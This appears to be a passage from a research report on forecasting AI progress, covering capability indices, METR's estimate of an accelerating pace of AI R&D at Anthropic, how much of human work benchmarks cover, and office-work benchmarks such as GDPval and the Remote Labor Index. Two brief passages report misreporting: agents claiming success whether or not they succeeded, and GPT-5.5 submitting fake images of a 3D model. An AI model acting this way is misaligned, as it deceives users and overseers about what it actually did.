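On the first three, two straight lines fit best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best.

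Epoch AI points out that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both, and a program can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. But WeirdML V2 also consists of programming tasks that a program can check. It differs in that a model has only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. If these conditions explain the result, the acceleration may not extend even to all programming tasks that a program can check. The result could also be due to too little data, since WeirdML V2 had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

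### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most detailed estimate of a recent acceleration covers only Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

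METR's main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. Anthropic adapted the code of Epoch AI and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, to data on about 300 models. Scores on the two indices are not directly comparable. METR calculated how fast the AECI had risen since October 2025 compared with the earlier period, and the answer varied with the method:

| Basis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
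|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

Progress that would have taken four years at the old pace takes about three years at 1.3 times that pace, two years at twice the pace, and 16 months at three times. The choice of models matters as well as the choice of tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the estimate rose from an earlier 1.7 to 1.9 because it now includes recent models that Anthropic uses internally and outsiders cannot test.

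METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Epoch AI's public scores also suggest a smaller acceleration. The record rose by about 13 points a year between September 2024 and October 2025, then by about 18 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 set a new record in June 2026. No model had beaten that record by the beginning of August, and counting those weeks lowers the recent rate to 15 points a year. Epoch AI describes progress since September 2024 as a single straight line.

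The two indices may differ because they contain different tasks. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's index comes more from difficult mathematics. Todd would give Anthropic's index more weight, because coding agents are more useful than mathematics for speeding up AI research. Someone forecasting AI performance on a broad range of office work has less reason to prefer Anthropic's index.

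Converting one index into another can also create an apparent disagreement. Anthropic's Mythos model looked like six months of progress in 2.2 months on the AECI, but seemed to be on trend in a chart that used Epoch AI's scale. According to a comment on Todd's post, both charts used the same data from Anthropic, which had been converted for the second chart.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also notes that the benchmarks in the AECI are increasingly saturated. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. A doubled pace on such tasks is therefore well supported for Anthropic, but it would be risky to assume the same pace for all the work general AI would have to do.

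### Predicting text instead of choosing tasks

A forecaster could also try to avoid choosing tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes measuring how well a model predicts text. He argues that most methods in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of data. Tracking how well models predict should therefore capture the main source of progress.

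Researchers measure a model's loss on text it has not seen in training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so better predictions give a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one-half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

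OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. His forecast still depends on tasks, because the loss alone does not measure what a model can do. Forecasters have to guess what a lower loss will bring from what models could do at higher losses.

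The loss also depends on the choice of text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that OpenAI measured the loss on material from its own codebase. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the later one. No capability index shows an acceleration close to sevenfold, so text prediction gives yet another estimate of how much progress has sped up.

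Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that the loss is an excellent research tool and can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But the loss leaves out the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. OpenAI's models differ even more:

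| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four models at predicting text but ranks only third on the index. Its lead over o3 in loss equals more than a year of progress at the pre-2026 rate, yet it scores 12 points lower than o3 on the index. The index covers a selection of tasks, many of which are probably easy to grade, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. o3's advantage might be smaller on work that is harder to grade.

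Kaplan also objects to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. A company could change its figure by choosing different training data or a different test format. A limit might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The first problem affects forecasts too, because a trend in loss is only useful if developers keep measuring it the same way. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so forecasters can compare how fast the companies' figures fall but not the figures themselves.

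Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress is not reflected in the loss. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, the ECI at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as the record ECI for such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or mixed training data. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a forecaster who tracks only text prediction will miss about half of the progress measured by the index.

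## How much of human work the benchmarks cover

Researchers sort benchmark tasks into the categories of O\*NET, the US database of occupations, to find out which kinds of work benchmarks neglect in favour of mathematics and programming. Coverage is the share of categories that have at least one benchmark task.

### Sorting benchmark tasks into kinds of work

In March 2026, Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford published *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a study of 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. They explain that engineers and economists describe the same work differently. An engineer writes "implement bubble sort", while O\*NET has an entry about writing, updating and maintaining computer programs. They used the language model GPT-5 to match the benchmark tasks to O\*NET entries.

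They classified each task by job family, such as management or legal work, and by which of 41 activities found in many jobs it involves, such as getting information or working with computers. The study calls the job families domains and the activities skills. A task can belong to several categories. For example, checking how a company has labelled its expenses counts as both finance and office support. To save money, the researchers drew tasks from most benchmarks in small batches until new batches added almost no new categories, which left 10,288 tasks to classify.

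On a sample of 90 tasks, human annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time. They tended to disagree about tasks like building a music recommendation system, which could be classed as media work because of its subject or as computing because of its method. Errors at this rate cannot explain why computing dominates the results, but they could easily double or halve the count for a job family with very few tasks.

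| Job family | Benchmark examples | US workers | Total annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 8,622 | 5.2 million | $564 billion |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | $870 billion |
| Management | 676 | 11.0 million | $1,326 billion |

Computing and mathematics has about 27 times as many benchmark examples per worker as management. Wang and colleagues put the field's share of US employment at 7.6%, but *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for a share of 3.5%. The field's 5.2 million workers are 7.6% of about 68 million people, less than half of the US workforce, so the higher figure probably counts only work that people do on a computer.

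Benchmark developers also neglect work that is mostly digital. By the study's estimate, 88% of management work is digital, but management gets only 1.4% of the examples. Legal work is 70% digital and gets 0.3%, and architecture and engineering is 71% digital and gets 0.7%. (The 676 management examples in the table would be about 3.5% of the total behind these percentages, so the study's two figures for management do not match, but both are low.)

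Benchmark coverage of work activities is just as uneven. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports 6,840 examples for working with computers and none for guiding subordinates or developing teams. Wang and colleagues attribute this to developers' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and check.

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills. OpenAI's GDPval has the widest coverage of any single benchmark, with 47.8% of domains and 58.5% of skills.

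### Why coverage falls as the categories get smaller

*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* reports that benchmarks cover 56.5% of work activities, but that figure equals 13 of 23 job families. Every domain percentage in the study is a multiple of 1/23, so Wang and colleagues apparently counted a family as covered once a single task fell into it. A share of job families doesn't show that benchmarks represent more than half of all work, and covering 56.5% of the thousands of work activities would be a far stronger result. The 85.4% coverage of skills likewise equals 35 of 41, and a skill with one example counts as much as one with thousands.

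Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (2026) uses smaller categories, the individual tasks in O\*NET. A language model matched the prompts of 29 benchmarks to these tasks, and Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five prompts match it. An occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered, and a job family counts if at least one of its occupations is.

| Category | Covered | Total | Coverage |
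|---|---|---|---|
| Job families | 16 | 22 | 73% |
| Occupations | 208 | 923 | 23% |
| Tasks | 924 | 18,797 | 5% |

All three percentages describe the same prompts, so someone can argue that benchmarks are broad by quoting the first or that they are narrow by quoting the last. Mercor also estimates that Americans spend about 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

The larger categories can be misleading. In law, the benchmarks concentrate on lawyers and include almost none of the work of legal secretaries or court clerks, even though AI could help with much of it. Law still looks like one of the best-tested fields because Mercor finds that five of the seven legal occupations are covered. Coverage can also be thin within an occupation. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), AI scores 0.88 on 114 items for economists, but those items represent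 only two of the ten relevant kinds of activity.

Mercor connects experts with AI companies and runs its own benchmarks, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps that new benchmarks could fill. The company acknowledges that its choices lower the coverage it reports. Its list of benchmarks is incomplete, it limited the number per job family, and it left out benchmarks on which the best models already score close to the maximum. The last choice matters most for forecasting, since some tasks may count as uncovered only because AI already does them well.

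Coverage also depends on which tasks are in the total. Mercor's total includes physical work, which a forecast about office jobs would leave out. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) classifies 12,464 O\*NET tasks as knowledge work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) kept 2,131 tasks that people do on a computer and that software agents might take over. If all of Mercor's 924 covered tasks were on both lists, coverage would be 7% of the knowledge work and 43% of the computer tasks.

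The right size of category depends on how well a model's result on one task predicts its results on similar tasks. A model that can draft a lease can probably draft a will, so counting every task separately makes the benchmarks look narrower than they are. Drafting a lease is much weaker evidence that the model can negotiate a settlement, although both are legal work. Hua and colleagues argue that an occupation is too broad a category for a benchmark and a component such as summarising is too narrow. They propose 18 activities in between, including investigation, inspection and advising.

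Wan and colleagues tried to fill the gaps with real questions that people had asked chatbots. They searched 4.5 million public conversations for questions matching O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", a level between tasks and broad skills. They found at least 50 suitable questions for each of 143 activities, or 6.9% of the total. They estimate that an exhaustive search would have cost 300 times as much and raised the share to 38.6%. For most activities, developers would therefore have to write new tasks or get them from employers.

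### Exposure scores rate tasks without testing AI on them

Economists can cover every task in O\*NET because they rate the tasks instead of testing AI on them. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock introduced the best-known ratings. For each task, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs without lowering quality. A task gets 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure score is the average over its tasks. According to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), the scores range from 0.069 for construction and extraction to 0.741 for computing and mathematics.

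Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents* repeats this method's best-known result, that language models could affect at least 10% of tasks for about 80% of US workers, and more than half of tasks for 19%. These figures do not measure what AI can do. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that the score does not record workers completing tasks with AI.

The scores depend on how much credit a task gets when the necessary software does not exist yet. If all tasks count equally, an occupation's score is

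score = a + d × b

where a is the share of tasks for which a model alone is enough, b the share that need more software, and d the credit for the latter. Suppose a is 20% and b is 50%. The usual credit of one-half gives a score of 45%, but the score could be anywhere from 20% with no credit to 70% with full credit. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven newer models rate all the tasks again. Most of the difference from the 2023 ratings came from tasks that need more software. With half credit, their main index counts fewer exposed workers than the old one, and with no credit it counts more. They argue that no data can settle which credit is right.

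A simple average also gives the same weight to a task that takes five minutes a week as to one that fills the day. O\*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, asked a language model which task takes longer in every pair of tasks in an occupation. They then calculated durations that fit these answers and add up to seven hours of work a day. The resulting order of tasks agreed moderately with the judgement of 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations.

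| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of working time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Massage therapists have many short tasks that AI could speed up, such as keeping records, but they spend most of their time on massage. Actuaries spend most of their time on a few long tasks, such as analysing statistics and calculating premiums. Weighting tasks by time changes 11 of the 25 occupations ranked as most exposed to AI, mainly replacing clerical jobs with analytical ones.

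Estimates of how much work AI can speed up also depend on how tasks are rated. Wan and colleagues asked a language model to play a worker, break each task into steps and estimate the time saved on each. They compared the results with an updated version of the 2023 method, which rates each task as a whole. For a restaurant host taking reservations, the whole-task method estimated that AI would save 80% to 100% of the time. The step-by-step estimate was at most 25%, because a chatbot without access to the booking system cannot do much. Across the economy, the share of occupations in which AI could save at least a quarter of the time on half of the tasks was 68.7% with the whole-task method and 46.6% with the step-by-step method.

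Data on what people use AI for provide only a limited check on ratings of which tasks are exposed to it. Wan and colleagues found little or no use of Anthropic's Claude for 79.4% of the tasks they had rated as exposed. People may be missing opportunities, the ratings may be too high, or people may be using other products for those tasks, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations. Mouchel and colleagues note that Anthropic's measure of use gives zero to any task that the 2023 ratings classed as unexposed, so it isn't fully independent of those ratings.

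Exposure scores can help a forecaster find gaps in a reference set by identifying tasks, such as those of legal secretaries, that AI could plausibly speed up but that benchmarks leave out. They do not give a success rate or a date, and their standard, halving the time a person needs, is much lower than doing the job without that person. Repeating the ratings every year would not produce a reliable trend, because the scores would change with the rater as well as the technology. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) comes closer to a forecast by rating whether reinforcement learning could teach a model each task, but this is still a judgement about tasks on which nobody has trained a model. Benchmarks provide success rates and trends, but only for the small part of work they include.

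### The limits of O\*NET

Both methods depend on a list of American jobs. Farming employs about a quarter of the world's workers but less than 2% of those in the United States, so a reference set that matched US employment perfectly would still misrepresent work worldwide. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) also found gaps in the data, with usable importance ratings for 17,951 of the 18,797 tasks and none for 26 occupations.

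The Department of Labor updates O\*NET every quarter, but the list of tasks changes slowly. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* cites O\*NET data from 2024 with 923 occupations and 18,796 tasks. Mouchel and colleagues report the same numbers for the version they used in November 2026, although AI had changed the way many people work in between. If an employee now spends the morning checking the work of AI agents, that task does not count until somebody adds it to the list.

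A list of separate tasks also leaves out much of the coordination that a job requires. O\*NET does include coordination tasks, and Hua and colleagues put 603 of their 12,464 knowledge-work tasks in that category. But people also have to coordinate while they do other tasks. They find out who is responsible for a decision, notice when one piece of work makes another unnecessary, and hand over results in a form that a colleague can use. Hua and colleagues give the example of SWE-bench, a set of software repairs. A good score shows that a model's changes pass the tests, but not whether the model can clarify what the customer wants, review other people's code or plan a release.

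Even if benchmarks covered all 18,796 tasks and a model passed every one, it might still be unable to do some of the jobs. A forecaster who treats covering every task as covering whole jobs will therefore tend to predict general AI too early.

### Whether skill at software carries over to other work

Narrow coverage would matter much less if models that improve at software also improved at everything else. There are good reasons to expect some carryover. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) point out in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* that office work takes place in spreadsheets, databases and browsers. An agent that writes its own programs can operate any of them. People already use coding agents to do their tax returns and organise their notes. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* calls software engineering an incubator for other uses of agents.

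The strongest evidence for this is a training experiment reported in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026). Researchers trained an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 coding tasks and then tested it on six benchmarks outside the training set. Its scores rose by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points. The model already knew most of the relevant facts, but it became better at keeping track of requirements, testing its work thoroughly and avoiding damage to things that already worked. These habits would help an accountant as well as a programmer. But the six benchmarks included software builds and command-line work, so the experiment is better evidence of transfer within software than of transfer to accounting. Evidence of transfer between fields is scarce because, according to *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), most open research of this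 kind trains models in a single field and reports the gains in that field.

Wan and colleagues provide evidence from a much wider range of work. They wrote artificial questions for 20 activities that public chatbot conversations covered well and 20 that they did not, and tested ten models on both. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the two groups, with an average correlation of 0.86. A forecaster can therefore expect a model that does better than another on familiar work to do better on neglected work too. But the models wrote answers to single questions rather than doing whole jobs, and another language model graded the answers. A ranking also doesn't show how well each model performs, so the best of the ten could be excellent at writing code and still be of little use for managing a team.

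Time horizons for computer use, as described earlier, have grown about as fast as those for software but are still about 40 times shorter. This could happen if skill at software carried over enough for computer use to improve at the same pace, but not enough to close the gap. But as with the capability indices, the pattern would look the same if developers had trained their models for both kinds of work at once.

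Ivanov and colleagues directly tested whether coding skill transfers to business work by giving coding agents 20 jobs of increasing difficulty at an invented company. The company was set up in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage orders, stock and staff. On ten easy jobs, such as creating invoices or choosing the cheapest supplier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% without special tools. Its performance broke down when it had to weigh several decisions and rules at once. When told to buy only from American suppliers, one agent looked for names containing words like "American" or "Northern", although the database listed each supplier's country.

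The agents nearly always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from coding, where a program that fails usually produces an error message. Odoo rejects a badly formed order but accepts one from the wrong supplier. The two models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, are from 2025, and newer models would probably do better on the same jobs. But much work outside software gives no immediate sign of a mistake, so an agent that relies on such signs will be less dependable there than you would expect from its coding scores.

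## Building task sets from the labour market

Measuring how much worse agents do at office work than at coding requires testing them on office work, so several groups have built task sets from the labour market. To build one, the developer picks a sampling frame (the list of work to draw from), draws tasks, supplies the files and background a worker would have, sets a human standard, grades the results and weights them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps for a benchmark that OpenAI named after gross domestic product (GDP).

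### From the whole economy to 1,320 tasks

The researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o labelled each occupation's O\*NET tasks as digital or not. An occupation qualified as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The final list has 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

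This frame leaves out smaller sectors and mostly physical occupations. An occupation can qualify even if 40% of its work happens away from a computer, but GDPval includes no tasks from that 40%.

Professionals in each occupation then wrote the tasks. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. They based each task on something they had produced at work, and wrote it up as a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. The full set has 1,320 tasks, at least 30 per occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the scores below are for those 220.

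Experts supplied the tasks as examples, so the set is not a random sample of a working week. They could only submit work that produced a deliverable, which excludes tasks such as calming an angry customer. A language model also flagged tasks that looked like five minutes' work. Half of the tasks in the full set take a person four hours or more, and the longest took 605 hours. Ordinary office days contain many shorter jobs, so in this respect the set is probably harder than the work it represents.

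Five tasks are too few to judge how well a model performs in an occupation. If a model were as good as the experts and won half of all comparisons, the standard error of its win rate would be 22 percentage points on five tasks, compared with about 3 on all 220.

### Context, human standard and grading

About two-thirds of GDPval's tasks come with reference files, and the request explains in detail what the product should contain. Finding this out is often a large part of a real job. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the explanations help by cutting the requests to 42% of their length, which removed hints such as where in a file to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also excludes tasks that require conversation, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten know-how.

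GDPval compares AI output with work produced by experienced professionals. Some definitions of general AI use a lower standard, the median worker. A forecast of when AI will match the median worker would therefore be too late if it relied on GDPval's win rate.

Another expert in the same occupation grades a model by comparing its work with the human expert's, without knowing which is which. The blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's models had improved roughly in a straight line, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5 about 15 months later. At that pace they would have reached 50% in early 2026, but OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

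A product that loses a comparison may still be useful. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing products, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. Their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases they preferred the model's product. If the sample was typical and the winning products were usable, about 18% of GPT-5's products were unfit for use. GPT-5 would then score 39% if its products had to match an expert's and 82% if they only had to be usable.

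This difference has a large effect on how much time a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a worker who tries the model once, checks the result, and does the task alone if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the time for checking, w the chance that the result is good enough, and H the time the worker needs without AI. On GDPval, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109. GPT-5 needed less than five minutes, but with w at 39% the whole process takes about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. If w is below about 28%, trying the model wastes time. If the worker accepts anything usable and w is 82%, the process takes about 185 minutes, less than half the time without AI.

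Expert grading is also expensive. Each model made three attempts at every task and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking more than an hour. The study's figures for checking time and cost imply a wage of about $47 an hour, so grading one model would cost more than $90,000. OpenAI offers an automatic grader but does not consider it a full substitute for experts.

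The last step is choosing how to weight the results. GDPval's overall score gives every occupation the same weight. If total wages in one occupation are ten times those in another, and a model wins 30% of comparisons in the first and 80% in the second, the plain average is 55% but the wage-weighted average is 35%. Weighting tasks by how long they take would probably lower GDPval scores, because models did best on tasks of less than two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

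### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index using the job categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, as their sampling frame. They bought most of the projects from freelancers, who supplied the brief, the input files and the finished product (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The final set has 240 projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including animation, architecture and product design. The median project had taken 11.5 hours to complete.

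Most of these projects are work that a client paid for. However, the researchers left out categories that involve physical work, teamwork or contact with clients. They also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. Leaving out the writing categories makes the score lower than it would be for freelance work as a whole. If writing made up a fifth of the market, a model that could do half of the writing and 2.5% of everything else would score 12% overall.

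An agent completes a project if its product is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators decide this by majority vote. When the benchmark launched, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects and earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

When agents fail almost everything, the completion rate hardly shows whether they are improving. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked evaluators to compare pairs of AI products, and turned the answers into Elo ratings like those of chess players. The human standard has a rating of 1,000. The predicted chance that an agent with rating E matches or beats it is

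p = 1 / (1 + 10^((1000 − E)/400))

Manus had an Elo rating of 509, which implies a chance of about 6%, more than twice its real completion rate. Elo ratings can show progress early, but a forecaster who converts them into completion rates may predict too early a date.

新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Center for AI Safety's July update, gives a new record of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% reflects larger budgets and better set-ups as well as better models. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that checked the work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other two $50, whereas no agent in the original study had used more than $30.

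### Expert workflows graded by code

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) wanted tasks as long as real projects without the cost of human graders. They grouped the digital occupations in the US government's classification into 55 subfields and asked experts for projects that had taken them days or weeks. They collected 1,490 tasks, of which 323 were still awaiting a final check at launch. Programs do most of the grading. When a task requires a language model as judge, as with a video clip, the model answers narrow yes-or-no questions.

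Requiring a checkable result changes the tasks. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because there is no correct answer to compare the result with. A suitable task is to rebuild a particular existing game, so that a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. The agent still has to use the software, but the original game's designers have already made the creative decisions.

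At launch in June 2026, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. The 47.5% mentioned earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra is for the current version, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

The 24.0% also depends on how many tasks of each difficulty the public set contains. Codex passed 38.1% of the 67 tasks in the easiest group, 22.7% of the 55 in the middle group and none of the 38 in the hardest. Sun and colleagues formed the easiest and hardest groups partly based on what existing agents could do. The middle group covers all 55 subfields, but it gives a small subfield as much weight as one that employs millions.

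### Simulated companies

These three benchmarks give the agent a complete assignment. To test whether an agent can find out what needs doing, developers have to simulate a workplace. An early example was TheAgentCompany, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere released in December 2024. It is an imaginary software company with internal websites, code repositories and simulated colleagues who answer chat messages. The best agent at the time completed 24% of the benchmark's 175 tasks. *WorkWorlds* (2026) notes that the environment resets for every task, so nothing an agent does in one task affects the next. The company also has no operating history.

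*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) extends the simulation to a full workday. The benchmark consists of 56 nine-hour days, each in a company with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent handles routine duties while running a project across departments, parts of which only colleagues can do. New events arrive during the day. An agent solves a day only if it completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved less than 20%.

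An all-or-nothing rule turns small differences in reliability into large differences in score. Suppose a day has ten duties. An agent that gets each duty right 85% of the time passes 20% of the days. To pass 70%, it needs to get each duty right about 96% of the time. Scores can therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly, even if reliability improves steadily.

| Benchmark | Human time | What counts as success | Best score at launch | Later score |
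|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Median 5 hours (public tasks) | An expert judges the product as good as a professional's or better | 47.6% | 70.9% (December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Median 11.5 hours | A reasonable client would accept the product, and it matches the freelancer's | 2.5% | 16.1% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Hours to weeks | The product gets full marks, mostly from programs | 24.0% | 47.5% (current version) |
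| ORGWorld | Simulated nine-hour day | The agent completes all duties and does nothing prohibited | 69.6% | – |

### Why one model gets such different scores

In autumn 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. It seems to be approaching expert level if judged by the first score, but able to do almost nothing if judged by the second. The benchmarks differ in how long their tasks are, how people grade them and what kind of work they involve.

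Task length probably explains only a small part of the gap between GPT-5's 39% on GDPval and its 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. The median task takes five hours on GDPval and 11.5 hours on the Remote Labor Index, a difference of 1.2 doublings. If success fell with length as steeply as on METR's software tasks (β = 0.6), GPT-5's 39% would drop to about 24%, still far above 1.7%. Length may matter even less, because 新智元 reports that the usual pattern of longer tasks being harder for AI did not hold on the Remote Labor Index.

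Missing context cannot explain much of the gap either, since both benchmarks supply a full brief. Differences in grading may explain more. Both benchmarks compare the model's work with a professional's, but GDPval's experts agree only 71% of the time on average, so a model whose work is always slightly worse will still win some comparisons. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94% of the time, and the researchers rechecked all the work that passed, so lucky wins were rare.

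The kind of work probably matters most. Many freelance projects involve video, three-dimensional models or drawings, where an agent has to look at what it has made and correct it. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI products and missing parts in 35.7%. On projects more like GDPval's tasks, such as writing a report or programming an interactive chart, agents sometimes matched the freelancers.

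Results from 2026 support this explanation. The best score on ORGWorld is more than four times the Remote Labor Index record, even though ORGWorld's strict grading rule and the need for agents to find much of the context themselves should both lower scores. Its mix of office procedures is therefore probably much easier for current models than design work, although part of the gap may arise because Fable 5.2 is newer than Fable 5 and a simulated nine-hour day may contain less than nine hours of human work. The kind of work also affects which model scores higher. In the same summer, Fable 5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on Agents' Last Exam (22.0% against 24.0%) but two and a half times as high on the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5 had a larger budget.

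The effect of a grading rule is easiest to see when researchers apply two rules to the same attempts. On the easiest tasks in Agents' Last Exam, Codex averaged 64.7% with partial credit but earned full marks on only 38.1% of them. The gap is wider in *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), a benchmark of 101 software assignments in which the agent must collect the requirements from company records and 26 simulated colleagues. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

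Xuan also measured the effect of missing context by giving two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start. The share of tests they passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but the share of assignments they completed did not change, so the measured effect depended on the grading rule. This is surprising because, if an assignment had six independent tests, raising the chance of passing each from 63% to 79% would raise the completion rate from 6% to 24%. The models must have kept failing at least one test in nearly every assignment for reasons other than missing information.

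Who does the grading also matters. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI graders on the Remote Labor Index, the graders overestimated GPT-5.5's completion rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a three-dimensional model, and a grader could discover they were fake only by opening the model. The AI graders ranked the models roughly correctly, but a forecaster who used their scores to predict when agents will reach a fixed threshold would get a date that is too early.

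A forecaster should choose the scoring rule that fits the prediction. Partial credit is reasonable for forecasting how much time AI will save people who check and finish its work. If nobody will check the work, only complete success should count.

### Physical work and work with people

All of these benchmarks leave out physical work. The broadest recent evidence on it comes from the ratings in Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), which estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed, but nursing and general repairs are not. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of all job tasks. If prices keep falling at the past rate, that share would take 40 years to reach 10%.

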